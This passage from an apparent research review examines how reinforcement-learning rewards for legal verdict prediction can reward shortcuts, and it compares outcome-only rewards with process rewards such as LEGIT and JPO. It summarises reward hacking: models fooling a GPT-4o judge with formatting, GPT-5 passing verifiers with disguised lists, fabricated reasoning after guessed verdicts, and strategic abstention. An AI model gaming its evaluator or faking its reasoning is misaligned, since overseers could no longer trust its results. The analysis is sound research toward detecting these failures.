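The trained models in this study were classifiers, so the results don't show how much a policy trained by reinforcement learning would rely on leaked wording. But an outcome reward could reinforce that reliance. Suppose the description of Hu's case had said that he "intentionally injured" the victim. One rollout might compare his conduct with each element of Article 234, while another takes the charge directly from the wording. Both name intentional injury, so they earn the same reward and the same advantage.

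GRPO reinforces a cue that gives the outcome away most strongly when only a few rollouts use it and the rest get the charge wrong. Once every rollout uses the cue, the case no longer changes the policy, but the model still relies on such cues, and this still affects its answers in other cases.

In principle, cases with misleading wording could discourage a model from copying the charge from the description. If the facts said "intentionally injured" but the court convicted the defendant of another offence, a model that copied the phrase would get no reward for the charge. Such cases are probably uncommon, because judges describe the facts in a way that fits their decision. A process reward would help only if it could distinguish reasoning based on the conduct from reasoning based on the court's description of it, because a model that picks up the charge from the wording can still write a plausible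 analysis of Article 234 afterwards.

Testing on new cases from the same source may not reveal the problem, because their wording has the same patterns. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this point about an older generation of models in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*. They examined predictions for the European Court of Human Rights by Legal-BERT, a model pre-trained on legal text. Keeping only the 5% of words that most influenced the model's predictions preserved 92.13% of its performance, and those words were mostly punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of". In one case, masking a single square bracket changed the prediction from no violations to violations of six articles.

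A square bracket does not reveal what a court decided, so this is shortcut learning without outcome leakage. But it suggests that even if researchers removed every phrase in the data that a lawyer would recognise as a clue, a model might still find patterns that no lawyer would think to look for.

### Cases the model may remember

A model may also have learned the outcome before it receives the case description, because courts publish many judgments online and its original training may have included them or later commentary on them. Watson and colleagues warn that the model may then be recalling the outcome rather than predicting it. They told the students not to search for the cases online, but there is no equivalent instruction for a model already trained on them.

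With an outcome-only reward, a model can be rewarded for remembering a case, just as it can for using leaked wording. A rollout that reproduces the recorded charge because the model has seen the judgment gets the same reward as one that works out the charge from the facts. Removing revealing phrases from the input doesn't prevent this, because the remaining details may still identify the case.

Chinese legal models illustrate the risk. CAIL2018 and its labels have been available since 2018, and its judgments were online before that. LegalOne's first training phase included judgments, and its last phase rewarded the model for predicting what courts had decided. If a case appeared in both phases, the model could recall the outcome rather than infer it.

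Using judgments issued after the model's original training ended reduces this risk. The judgments from 2024 to 2026 that Kang and colleagues collected for JPO have this further benefit if the base model is older than the cases. But a split by date doesn't remove outcome leakage, because even a new judgment contains facts that a judge wrote to explain a decision.

### Cleaner inputs

The most direct remedy is to train on documents written before the decision. In the Employment Tribunal, these would include the worker's claim form and the employer's response, but researchers can rarely obtain them. These documents also tend to give only one side's account. Medvedeva and McBride cite studies that predicted outcomes with 67% accuracy from plaintiffs' claims and 61% from complaint documents.

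For appeals, the model can be given the lower court's ruling, because it was written before the higher court's decision. In a German study of tax cases, this approach gave an F score of 0.57. Using lower-court rulings introduces a different bias, because losing parties don't appeal every case and many courts publish only some of their decisions.

When early documents aren't available, researchers can try to imitate them. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) uses facts, statutes, precedents and arguments to simulate the point when an Indian court receives a case. Such a simulation depends on keeping hindsight out of the text, and the tribunal summaries show that this is difficult.

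Another approach, legal fact prediction, has the model predict which facts the court will find before predicting what it will decide. Watson and colleagues cite work on this by Liu, Tong and others (2025). The approach is closer to what a lawyer does before a hearing, but the reference answers would still come from judgments, so a reward for matching them would teach the model to reproduce the court's selection of facts.

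The test data may be easier to fix than the training data. Medvedeva and McBride accept that a model can learn from judgments, as long as it is tested only on information from before the decision. They think the most reliable test is to collect material on pending cases, record the model's predictions and wait for the courts to rule. This would also ensure that the model had not seen the judgments in training. The process is slow, but a group that has trained a model on old verdicts would need only a modest number of new ones to test it.

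An audit like the one by Watson and colleagues is quicker. Before reinforcement learning, researchers could train a simple classifier to predict outcomes from suspicious phrases alone, and treat high accuracy as a warning. After training, they could compare the model's accuracy on cases whose descriptions leak the outcome with its accuracy on cases whose descriptions don't.

It is unclear whether anyone has audited a dataset used in reinforcement learning for this kind of leakage. In LEGIT, a language model extracted the facts of each case from the entire judgment. The closest check of that dataset is Lee and colleagues' inspection of 50 training cases. They looked for statements in the facts that weren't neutral, but they mainly checked whether each case contained enough information to answer it. An audit for leakage would also have to check whether the facts gave away the outcome.

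## Right verdicts from unsound reasoning

Even if researchers removed every leaked clue from the case descriptions, an outcome-only reward would still encourage shortcuts. If a model's reasoning contains a misread statute and an invented fact but still ends with the right charge, the reward makes both errors more probable along with the charge. The harm depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right verdict.

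### How often unsound reasoning earns the reward

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a policy's traces contain sound reasoning and that 90% of those reach the court's verdict. If the verdict is yes or no, such as whether an appeal succeeds, the unsound traces might still match it half the time. Out of 100 traces, 27 sound ones and 35 unsound ones would then earn the reward, so only about 44% of the rewarded traces would be sound.

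Naming the right charge by luck is much harder because there are many to choose from. If unsound traces name the right one only 5% of the time, about 89% of the rewarded traces are sound.

| Unsound traces that are right | Sound traces rewarded, out of 100 | Unsound traces rewarded, out of 100 | Sound share of rewarded traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| 20% | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| 5% | 27 | 3.5 | 89% |

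A long list of charges therefore offers some protection, but less than its length suggests, because a few charges account for most cases in datasets such as CAIL2018. If one charge made up 20% of a dataset, a policy that named it whenever its reasoning failed would be right in 20% of those failures, as in the middle row.

GRPO compares each trace only with others for the same case, so its effect on guessing varies by case. Where the court convicted the defendant of the common charge, all 70 unsound traces are right, compared with 27 of the 30 sound ones, so training favours guessing slightly. In every other case the guess is wrong and training favours the sound traces. With these figures and groups of eight rollouts, training increases guessing overall only if one outcome covers more than about 88% of the cases. No charge in CAIL2018 is that common, but one outcome could be in a set of yes-or-no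 appeals.

Once a policy relies on guessing, all eight rollouts for a rare offence may name the common charge. The charge reward can't correct them, because it is the same for all of them. If one rollout names the rare charge, training reinforces it strongly, even if it does so by accident.

Guessing the most common outcome is a known problem in legal classifiers. For example, a simple network that Xiao and colleagues trained was highly accurate overall but failed on most rare charges. The same problem is still only a prediction for policies trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. Researchers could test it by reporting recall for each charge before and after training.

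### Kinds of reward hacking

Guessing is one of many ways to raise a reward without doing the task better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort these ways by what the policy exploits. The policy can exaggerate surface features that tend to score well, such as length or a confident tone. It can reach the right answer by a shortcut and make up the reasoning. It can also exploit weaknesses in the evaluator or, if it has access to tools, tamper with the tests and logs the evaluator depends on.

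Made-up reasoning is the main danger when the reward depends only on the verdict. Tampering with the scoring program is much less of a concern, because a model that only writes text about a case can't access that program.

Weak evaluators are a problem wherever another language model compares the prediction with the judgment, as in LegalOne and LEGIT. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text in a way that led the judge, GPT-4o, to accept wrong answers to short factual questions. The model seemed to have improved, but only 6.7% of its supposedly correct responses contained the reference answer. The problem did not recur after the researchers switched to a simpler judge. Exact matching of charges and article numbers prevents this because formatting doesn't affect whether they match.

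Exact matching can still have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats defects in the checker's code as a separate class of loophole and, before training, feeds the checker unusual answers to find them. A legal example might be a checker that accepts "theft or fraud" because it only looks for the word "theft".

A loophole must also appear in the policy's own responses before GRPO can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this condition to predict which fake answers will spread. The researchers fine-tuned policies to produce 14 families of fake answers at rates from 0.3% to 4%, then measured how often each judge accepted them. The number of rewarded fakes in a training step depends on both rates, as does the number of rewarded unsound traces in the table above. Sampling about 4,000 responses, roughly 5% of what a training run generates, was enough to find every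 family that could spread. A similar audit would be practical for a legal model.

Reward hacking is most deliberate when a model works out what its evaluator will reward. OpenAI has found training checkpoints of several frontier models that reason explicitly about this. That evidence comes from outside law, and a policy can learn a shortcut without this awareness as long as the shortcut receives more reward than its other responses.

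### Choosing the verdict first

A policy can also settle on a verdict because a case resembles others and then write reasons that lead to it. Researchers have seen something like this in mathematics. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome-only reward. They collected solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and sorted the faults into six types:

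| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the conditions under which an operation is valid | 34 |
| Reaching the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Generalising from a few examples | 21 |
| Jumping to the answer without a derivation ("miracle steps") | 21 |
| Relying on an unproven assumption that happens to be true | 18 |
| Making an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. The model could evidently often find the answer without deriving it. The researchers suspect that it memorised some answers during its original training, but they call the link correlational.

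They also thought the model was unlikely to be guessing, because the answers in one of their tests can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and those in another include equations and functions. Guessing can't be ruled out this way for court decisions, because an appeal has two main outcomes and CAIL2018 has 202 charges, most of them rare, so 64 guesses would cover nearly every case. A better test for law would use only the model's first answer and compare its accuracy with and without reasoning. If the two were about equal, the written reasons would probably be contributing little to the verdict.

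Several of the other faults have counterparts in law. A trace might assume intent because the victim was badly hurt, or apply an offence without checking whether the defendant was old enough to be criminally responsible. It might get the value of stolen goods wrong, but not by enough to change the sentencing range. An outcome-only reward treats all of these traces as correct if the verdict is right.

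In legal training, the evidence for this route is only suggestive. In the drainage-pipe case, the JPO model may have settled on 10 months first and then added the surrender and the confession to justify it, but it may equally have reduced the sentence because of these common mitigating factors. The JPO model is asked for facts, articles, charge and sentence in that order, but that order doesn't prove that each one led to the next. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards don't fully capture why particular facts satisfy a statute or why a neighbouring charge should be excluded.

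*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) offers a more direct test called TRACE. It cuts a reasoning trace short at various points, makes the model answer, and measures how early the answer would earn the reward. A model that uses a shortcut tends to reach a rewarded answer sooner than one that has to solve the problem. In mathematics, TRACE detected reward hacking over 65% better than the strongest 72-billion-parameter model that the researchers used to check the traces for it.

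Law would need a different baseline because an early answer isn't suspicious in an easy case. Any lawyer can quickly see that a man who took a bicycle from a shop and sold it has probably committed theft. It would be more suspicious if a model settled on a charge just as early in cases where lawyers have to weigh two similar offences.

### Avoiding commitment

A policy can also write a long legal discussion and never give an answer. This has happened in legal training, though with a reward that took no account of the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from the LegalBench collection. They used GRPO with a reward for sounding like a lawyer:

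reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each term measures how far a response is above or below the original model's average, capped at three standard deviations. The researchers then tested the model on 320 other questions from the same 16 tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
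| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |

The fall in accuracy comes entirely from missing answers. After training, the model answered only about 35 of the 320 questions and got about 23 of those right. These are too few answers to show that it had kept its ability to answer, let alone improved. In a smaller test during training, it answered five of 84 questions and got one right.

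The limit on response length may be a simpler explanation for what Sahoo and Shenk call strategic abstention. They limited responses to 256 tokens and told the model to put its answer at the end. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit in 256 tokens. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ended before the model reached the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk accept that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or the limit cut off its answers. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to settle this. They also ran the experiment only once, with one model and one set of weights.

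The paper includes a proof that never answering maximizes such a reward. However, two responses with the same citations, jargon and length earn the same reward whether or not they contain an answer. Non-answers score higher only because responses with answers tend to be shorter, or because the answer takes up space that could have gone to text that earns more reward.

An earlier abstract by Sahoo and Shenk, on the conference's website, described 89.3% of the trained model's citations as structurally implausible hallucinations. The revised paper drops this figure. Most responses contained no citation that the checking program could read, and each such response had scored zero for plausibility. All 12 case names that the program extracted from the smaller test passed its check of form, but this doesn't show that the cases exist.

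The experiment is good evidence that a reward for legal style can ruin a model's usefulness. It also shows a failure that an outcome reward guards against, because a response without a verdict can't match the court's. Sahoo and Shenk recommend adding a term for correctness, and calculate that it would have to be worth more than about 2 points for a short, correct response to compete. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on their scale, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0.

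If an outcome-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or no answer, guessing is never worse than admitting uncertainty. Such a reward trains a model to give a verdict even when the description lacks the facts needed to reach one, as in a few of the LEGIT cases. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, answering would have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes abstention one of the aims of training, so that a question the model declines can go to another model or back to the same one for a second attempt.

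### Listing answers instead of finding the rule

The clearest evidence that a weak checker causes shortcuts comes from logic puzzles. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and the list passed a checker that tested only whether the answer gave each train the right direction. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, each identified by name.

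To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, left their properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing because the renamed puzzle has the same logical structure as the original.

GPT-5 gave answers that passed the first check but failed the second on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, while the smaller GPT-5 nano did so on 368. GPT-5 mini gave more such answers when it was set to reason for longer, rising from none at the lowest setting to 32 and then more than 80. Models trained without verifiable rewards never gave them, although the researchers had to presume how the GPT models were trained. Training with verifiable rewards didn't always lead to these shortcuts. The open model OLMo-3 32B produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced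 13.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, using the ordinary checker as the reward for one and the renaming check for the other. The first model's scores on the two checks separated after about 250 steps, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. The model trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap.

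The trick doesn't apply directly to verdicts. In the puzzles, the model is given the right labels and has to produce a rule, so it can copy the labels into its answer. In legal judgment prediction, the model has to predict the label of a single case, which it isn't given unless the case description leaks the outcome. The nearest equivalent would be a model that names every plausible charge, which JPO's reward already discourages.

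Researchers could change the names, places and dates in a case without changing any legally relevant facts, then check whether the model gives the same verdict. This could expose a model that recognises a particular case, but not one that always guesses the most common charge, since that guess doesn't depend on names. To catch that model, they would also have to change a relevant fact, such as whether the defendant used force to take the goods, and check that the verdict changes. The renamed cases can keep their original labels, but a lawyer would have to decide the right verdict for cases with changed facts.

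### A theoretical bound on shortcuts

If shortcuts succeed often enough in training, more data of the same kind may not remove them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, put this as a theorem. They assume that a problem contains both a feature that genuinely determines the answer and a shortcut that merely goes along with it. They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn and that, in the training data, it predicts the reward so well that the genuine feature adds nothing. Training then tends towards a model that uses only the shortcut. On new kinds of problems, such a model has an average error of at least

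(1 − η) × δ

where η is the share of problems on which the shortcut still works and δ is the smallest average error on the rest. If the shortcut works on 80% of problems and the model's error on the others is at least 0.5, its average error can't fall below 0.1. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more examples help only if they include cases where the shortcut fails.

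Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. If the shortcut explains the whole reward, an outcome-only reward cannot favour the genuine feature. The theorem doesn't show how often real data are like that. The exact version is unlikely to hold for criminal judgments, because no easy cue gives the right charge in every case. Guessing a common charge fails whenever the defendant committed a rare offence, and those failures lower the reward, so training can still favour a better method. But the point about data still applies. Another million ordinary theft judgments would do little to teach a model the difference between theft and fraud, while a few thousand borderline cases might.

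Chen and colleagues also tested models on 472 mathematics problems and on versions of them with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. The same model trained with a process reward scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Some outcome-trained models restated the new rule but then used the old one.

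These results don't show that the outcome reward caused the weakness, because the comparison doesn't include the models before either kind of training. The shortcut was also ordinary arithmetic, which a model learns long before reinforcement learning begins. Still, legislatures amend statutes, so law has a natural version of this test. Researchers could give a model trained on old verdicts the text of an amended article and see whether it applies the amendment or decides as courts did before.

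### Evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning

There is a good reply to all this, and it starts from the same arithmetic. In the yes-or-no example, only 44% of the rewarded traces are sound, but this is still more than the 30% the policy began with. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the general result. If sound traces are right more often than unsound ones, and the group of rollouts is large enough, GRPO gives sound traces a positive advantage on average and unsound traces a negative one:

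average advantage of sound traces = (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

average advantage of unsound traces = −p × (α − β) / σ

Here p is the share of traces that are sound, α is the chance that a sound trace reaches the right verdict, β is the same chance for an unsound trace, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the yes-or-no example, the averages are +0.58 for sound traces and −0.25 for unsound ones. If unsound traces are right only 5% of the time, the averages become +1.29 and −0.55. An unsound trace that reaches the right verdict gains as much as a sound one that does, but most wrong traces are unsound, so training tends to make sound reasoning more common.

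The result depends on α being larger than β, which may not hold for some shortcuts in law. If sound reasoning matches the court 90% of the time and a leaked phrase reveals the verdict 98% of the time, training favours reliance on the phrase. The theorem also treats all unsound traces alike, although some shortcuts are more accurate than others. The policy in the yes-or-no example is right 62% of the time overall, so a shortcut that is right 75% of the time will initially become more common. It becomes less common only when the policy's overall accuracy passes 75%, and training may stop before then.

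Wen and colleagues support their theorem with an experiment on math problems. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved only if at least one of up to 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The trained model solved more problems at every number of attempts. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

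Other results are less encouraging. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that training made correct answers more likely on each attempt but reduced the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. The researchers also read some of the traces to check whether the untrained model had only been lucky. In one set where both models answered 25 questions, the untrained model had at least one sound trace for 24 of them and the trained model for 23. This suggests that the model could already produce much of the sound reasoning before training, and that training mainly made it do so more reliably. Mang and colleagues still found many unsound solutions after training with an outcome-only reward.

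All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where readers can usually agree on whether a step is valid. Legal models predict verdicts better after reinforcement learning, as Dai and colleagues found for prison terms, but the improvement could come from better reasoning or better guessing. One of the few direct pieces of evidence from law suggests that reasoning gets worse, since Lee and colleagues' LEGIT model covered fewer of the relevant legal issues after training on outcomes alone. To find out whether this is typical, researchers could have lawyers assess reasoning traces from before and after training, without telling them which are which or what the court decided.

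## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the outcome

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, so several groups reward both the verdict and features of the reasoning that a program can score. LEGIT's reward compares the issues in a response with the issues the court decided. JPO's reward compares the articles, charge and sentence with one another and with the facts. Other projects score the model's confidence or its searches for legal sources.

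### Points for each legal issue

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a process reward and an outcome-only reward by training the same model with each. For the process reward, they used a language model to turn every judgment into a tree. The top of the tree holds the plaintiff's claim and the court's order. Below it are the issues that led to the order, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. Issues can have sub-issues, and the median case has seven issues.

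In the insurance case about a possible choking death, for example, the court dismissed the claim because the insurer didn't have to pay. That conclusion depended on two smaller issues. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous, but it found too little evidence that the insured person had choked on a rice cake, which would have been an external cause. The tree therefore has three issues below the order.

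A response can earn up to 10 points:

score = 5 × order + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues covered and decided correctly / N)

Here "order" is 1 if the predicted order matches the court's and 0 otherwise, N is the number of issues below the order, and "correctly" means the way the court decided them. Suppose a response to the insurance case predicts dismissal and agrees with the court about the insurer's duty and the choking, but never discusses whether the death was sudden. It earns 5 + 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3, or 8.33 points. The paper's illustration gives 8.67, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A response that predicts dismissal without discussing any of the issues still earns 5.

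Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-3-4B with GRPO. They rewarded one version only for the order and the other on the full score. The table shows the results on 300 test cases. It also includes the untrained model's results when given the statutes and precedents the court had cited.

| Gemma-3-4B | Order (max. 5) | Coverage (max. 2) | Correctness (max. 3) | Total (max. 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
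| Untrained | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| Untrained, with the court's citations | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 |
| Trained on the order only | not reported | not reported | not reported | 4.31 |
| Trained on the full score | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 |

(The paper's text gives the last total as 4.77.) Training on the full score raised the share of correct orders from about 36% to 52%. Lee and colleagues don't break down the order-only model's 4.31 points, but they say it got fewer orders right than the model trained on the full score. This is surprising, because the order was almost the only thing its training rewarded.

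One likely reason is that the issue points let GRPO distinguish between rollouts even when they all have the wrong order. If a policy gets the order right 10% of the time in a hard case, about 43% of its groups of eight contain no correct order. The policy learns nothing from those groups if the reward depends only on the order. Under the full score, rollouts that decided more of the issues correctly still earn a higher reward.

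Getting the smaller issues right may also help with the larger ones. When GPT-4.1 correctly decided every smaller issue it mentioned, it was right about the issue above them 92% of the time. This fell to 58% when it mentioned no smaller issues and to 34% when it got at least one wrong. These are only correlations, and a difficult case could cause mistakes at both levels.

The model trained on the full score produced better orders but covered fewer of the issues, about 54% compared with 60% before training. It correctly decided roughly 70% of the issues it covered, up from 56%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stick to straightforward issues and avoid subtler ones that might lead it to the wrong order.

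The weights make this a sensible strategy. In a case with seven issues, mentioning one of them earns 2/7 of a point, or about 0.29. If discussing it lowers the chance of a correct order by 6 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.30 points, so the policy scores higher by omitting the issue unless it is likely to decide that issue correctly. A response that omits the difficult issues is of limited use to a lawyer, even when it predicts the order correctly.

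This fall in coverage is relative to the untrained model. The paper doesn't give the coverage after order-only training, so we don't know whether it was higher or lower than after training on the full score. Unlike training, supplying the court's citations raised coverage considerably and the order score only slightly. Lee and colleagues therefore think that retrieving legal sources and training on the full score could work well together.

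The experiment is small. No training run was repeated, and the 0.46-point gap between the two rewards is equivalent to about 28 correct orders out of 300. Training took 41.6 hours with the full score and 18.6 hours with the order-only reward. Much of the extra time probably went into judging the individual issues, but the runs may also have differed in length because both used early stopping.

The scores also depend on the judge models. Gemma-3-27B, the judge in training, agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of about 0.40, below the usual minimum of 0.67. Its agreement with Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge in testing, was 0.66. When the same two models instead gave each response a single mark out of 10, their agreement was only 0.22, so asking separate questions about each issue makes judging more consistent. But if both judges accept the same mistake, the policy can learn it in training and receive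 credit for it again in testing.

A policy could exploit the coverage points by listing every argument that either party might raise, because a mention is enough to earn points and irrelevant issues carry no penalty. The trained model did the opposite, but the incentive to list arguments would grow if coverage had more weight in the reward. The tree also records only the court's reasoning, so a sound argument that the judge never considered earns no points.

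### Consistency between the parts of an answer

Kang and colleagues wanted to avoid using a language model as a judge, because its scores may reflect its own preferences. Their method, JPO, instead uses formulas and statistics from past cases. The total reward combines three parts:

reward = 0.75 × outcome + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

The structure part checks for four steps in the reasoning trace: the facts, the articles, the charge and the sentence. For each step that appears, the program adds

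weight × min(log(1 + η × length / target length), 1)

where η is a constant. A longer step earns more until it reaches the cap, which discourages empty steps. The content of the step makes no difference.

The consistency part is the average of three scores:

facts to articles = average of P(article | facts) over the predicted articles

articles to charge = average of (strength of the link to the charge / 2) over the predicted articles

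charge to sentence = p(predicted sentence | charge) / highest value of p for that charge

Kang and colleagues linked the facts to articles with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that treats each word in the facts as separate evidence for an article. They linked articles to charges with a table that assigns 2 to an article that directly governs a charge, 1 to an indirectly relevant article and 0 to any other. To score the sentence for a charge, they fitted a bell curve to the sentences for that charge in the training data and cut it off at the shortest and longest. If an answer has several charges, the program uses the strongest link for each article and averages the sentence score over the charges.

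As defined, all three scores depend only on the facts and the final answer. The reasoning trace affects the reward only through its layout and the length of its steps. Two responses with the same answer, layout and step lengths therefore earn the same reward, even if one invents a surrender, as JPO's model seems to have done in the drainage-pipe case. The consistency score is more a check of the answer, based on other cases, than a check of the reasoning.

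The sentence score rewards typical sentences, even when the facts justify an unusual one. A sentence equal to the average for the charge earns 1. One that is a standard deviation above or below the average earns exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, and one that is two standard deviations away earns about 0.14.

Suppose the sentences for a charge average 14 months with a standard deviation of 6, and the model can't tell whether the court gave 14 months or 26. If the four outcome terms have equal weights, the sentence term adds an expected 0.117 to the total for predicting 14 months and 0.101 for predicting 26. Including the consistency score raises these to 0.180 and 0.109, so the advantage of predicting the typical sentence grows from 0.016 to 0.071. A model that could tell the court gave 26 months would still get a higher reward for predicting 26, so the bias towards the average matters most in uncertain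 cases.

The score for facts and articles can penalize a response for citing a second correct article. The probabilities of all the articles add up to 1, so the average for two articles can't exceed 0.5. In the theft example, a response that correctly cited both Article 264 and Article 67 would score at most 0.5, while one that left out Article 67 could score close to 1. The outcome reward favors citing both if the record lists both. Still, a missing secondary article is the most common error after JPO, accounting for 27.5% of the remaining errors. The score for facts and articles may contribute to this, although the training data also encourage such omissions, since most records list only one article.

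An answer can also be consistent but wrong. If a response to the same case wrongly calls the crime fraud and cites Article 266, it still earns full marks for the link between the charge and the article, because the two match.

JPO also adjusts the advantage for individual tokens, giving more weight to tokens the model was uncertain about and to steps with high consistency scores. With the researchers' settings, a token whose importance is 0.2 above the average for the response gets 12% more credit if the response did well and 12% less blame if it did badly.

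### How much JPO's extra rewards help

Kang and colleagues tested several ways of training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 20,396 cases from their own dataset. The table gives F scores for articles and charges. The sentence score uses the same formula as the sentence reward.

| Training | Articles | Charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.295 |
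| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with an outcome-only reward | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuning, then JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

PPO is Proximal Policy Optimization. The last two rows give the most relevant comparison because both models started from the same fine-tuned model. JPO's advantage is about 0.03 on articles, 0.05 on charges and 0.08 on sentences.

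To find where the advantage came from, Kang and colleagues added JPO's components one at a time. Starting from the outcome-only score of 0.454 for sentences, giving more weight to uncertain tokens raised it to 0.466. The structure and consistency rewards raised it to 0.501, and weighting tokens by consistency raised it to 0.536. They also retrained JPO with parts removed:

| Version of JPO | Articles | Charges | Sentence |
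|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |
| Without the structure reward | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.512 |
| Without the consistency reward | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| Without only the facts-to-articles score | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.520 |
| Without only the articles-to-charge score | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.513 |
| Without only the charge-to-sentence score | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.497 |

Of the three consistency scores, the one for typical sentences improved sentence prediction the most. The model may have learned to reason better about punishment, or only to move uncertain predictions towards the mean. Doing the latter often improves average accuracy, and a reward for typical sentences teaches a model to do it. Comparing the models on cases where the court gave an unusually short or long sentence would help to separate the two explanations.

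Giving these rewards more weight doesn't always help. When outcome, structure and consistency each made up a third of the total, the sentence score fell to 0.494 and the article score to 0.904. Kang and colleagues also adapted two rival methods to their data. Their versions of Legal∆ and the issue-tree reward scored 0.479 and 0.488 on sentences, between the outcome-only reward and JPO. It is hard to know how well these adaptations represent the originals, especially because LEGIT's trees were made for civil and administrative cases.

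### Experts, edited facts and the teacher's explanations

Better predictions don't prove better reasoning, so Kang and colleagues also had three legal experts rate the reasoning. The experts read responses from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B to 800 cases, without knowing which version produced each one, and marked each step as satisfactory or not.

| Model | Facts | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
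| Untrained | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| JPO | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The researchers then compared these ratings with the automatic consistency scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for the sentence score, 0.67 for facts and articles, 0.71 for articles and charges, and 0.72 for the overall score. Kang and colleagues conclude that their formulas capture real differences in the quality of reasoning.

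The expert ratings and consistency scores may agree simply because both depend on whether the answer is correct. Experts are likely to reject a step that leads to the wrong charge, and a wrong charge often lowers the consistency scores too. A stricter test would compare the ratings and scores only among responses with the same correct answer. Because the consistency scores depend only on the facts and the answer, they would be identical for such responses to the same case and couldn't explain any difference in how experts rated the reasoning.

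GPT-5.2 rated the model trained with an outcome-only reward, which the experts had not rated. It gave each explanation a mark from 1 to 5 for legal soundness, factual grounding and coherence, and its instructions didn't mention JPO's four steps. Over 500 cases, the average mark was 3.14 for fine-tuning alone, 3.36 for the outcome-only reward and 3.90 for JPO. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the models in the same order. If these ratings are accurate, the outcome-only reward improved the reasoning a little and JPO improved it much more. But a model may also give higher marks to explanations that end in the right answer.

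Another test checked whether the models responded to the facts. In each of 500 cases, people with legal training changed one decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The untrained model changed its article, charge or sentence in the expected direction in 43% of cases, the fine-tuned model in 61% and the JPO model in 83%.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't name the same charge regardless of the details. Kang and colleagues also take it as evidence that the written reasoning determines the answer, but a simple classifier that gives longer sentences for more serious injuries could pass the test without writing any reasoning. Researchers could check this by editing the reasoning, for example by changing the article in the second step, and seeing whether the charge changes. The test also doesn't show how much the process rewards contributed, because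 Kang and colleagues didn't run it on the outcome-only model.

The fine-tuning data seem to have mattered as much as the reward. To produce the reasoning for fine-tuning, Kang and colleagues gave a larger teacher model both the case and the court's decision. In early experiments, the teacher often started from the decision and worked backwards to justify it. The researchers then required it to reason forwards from the facts.

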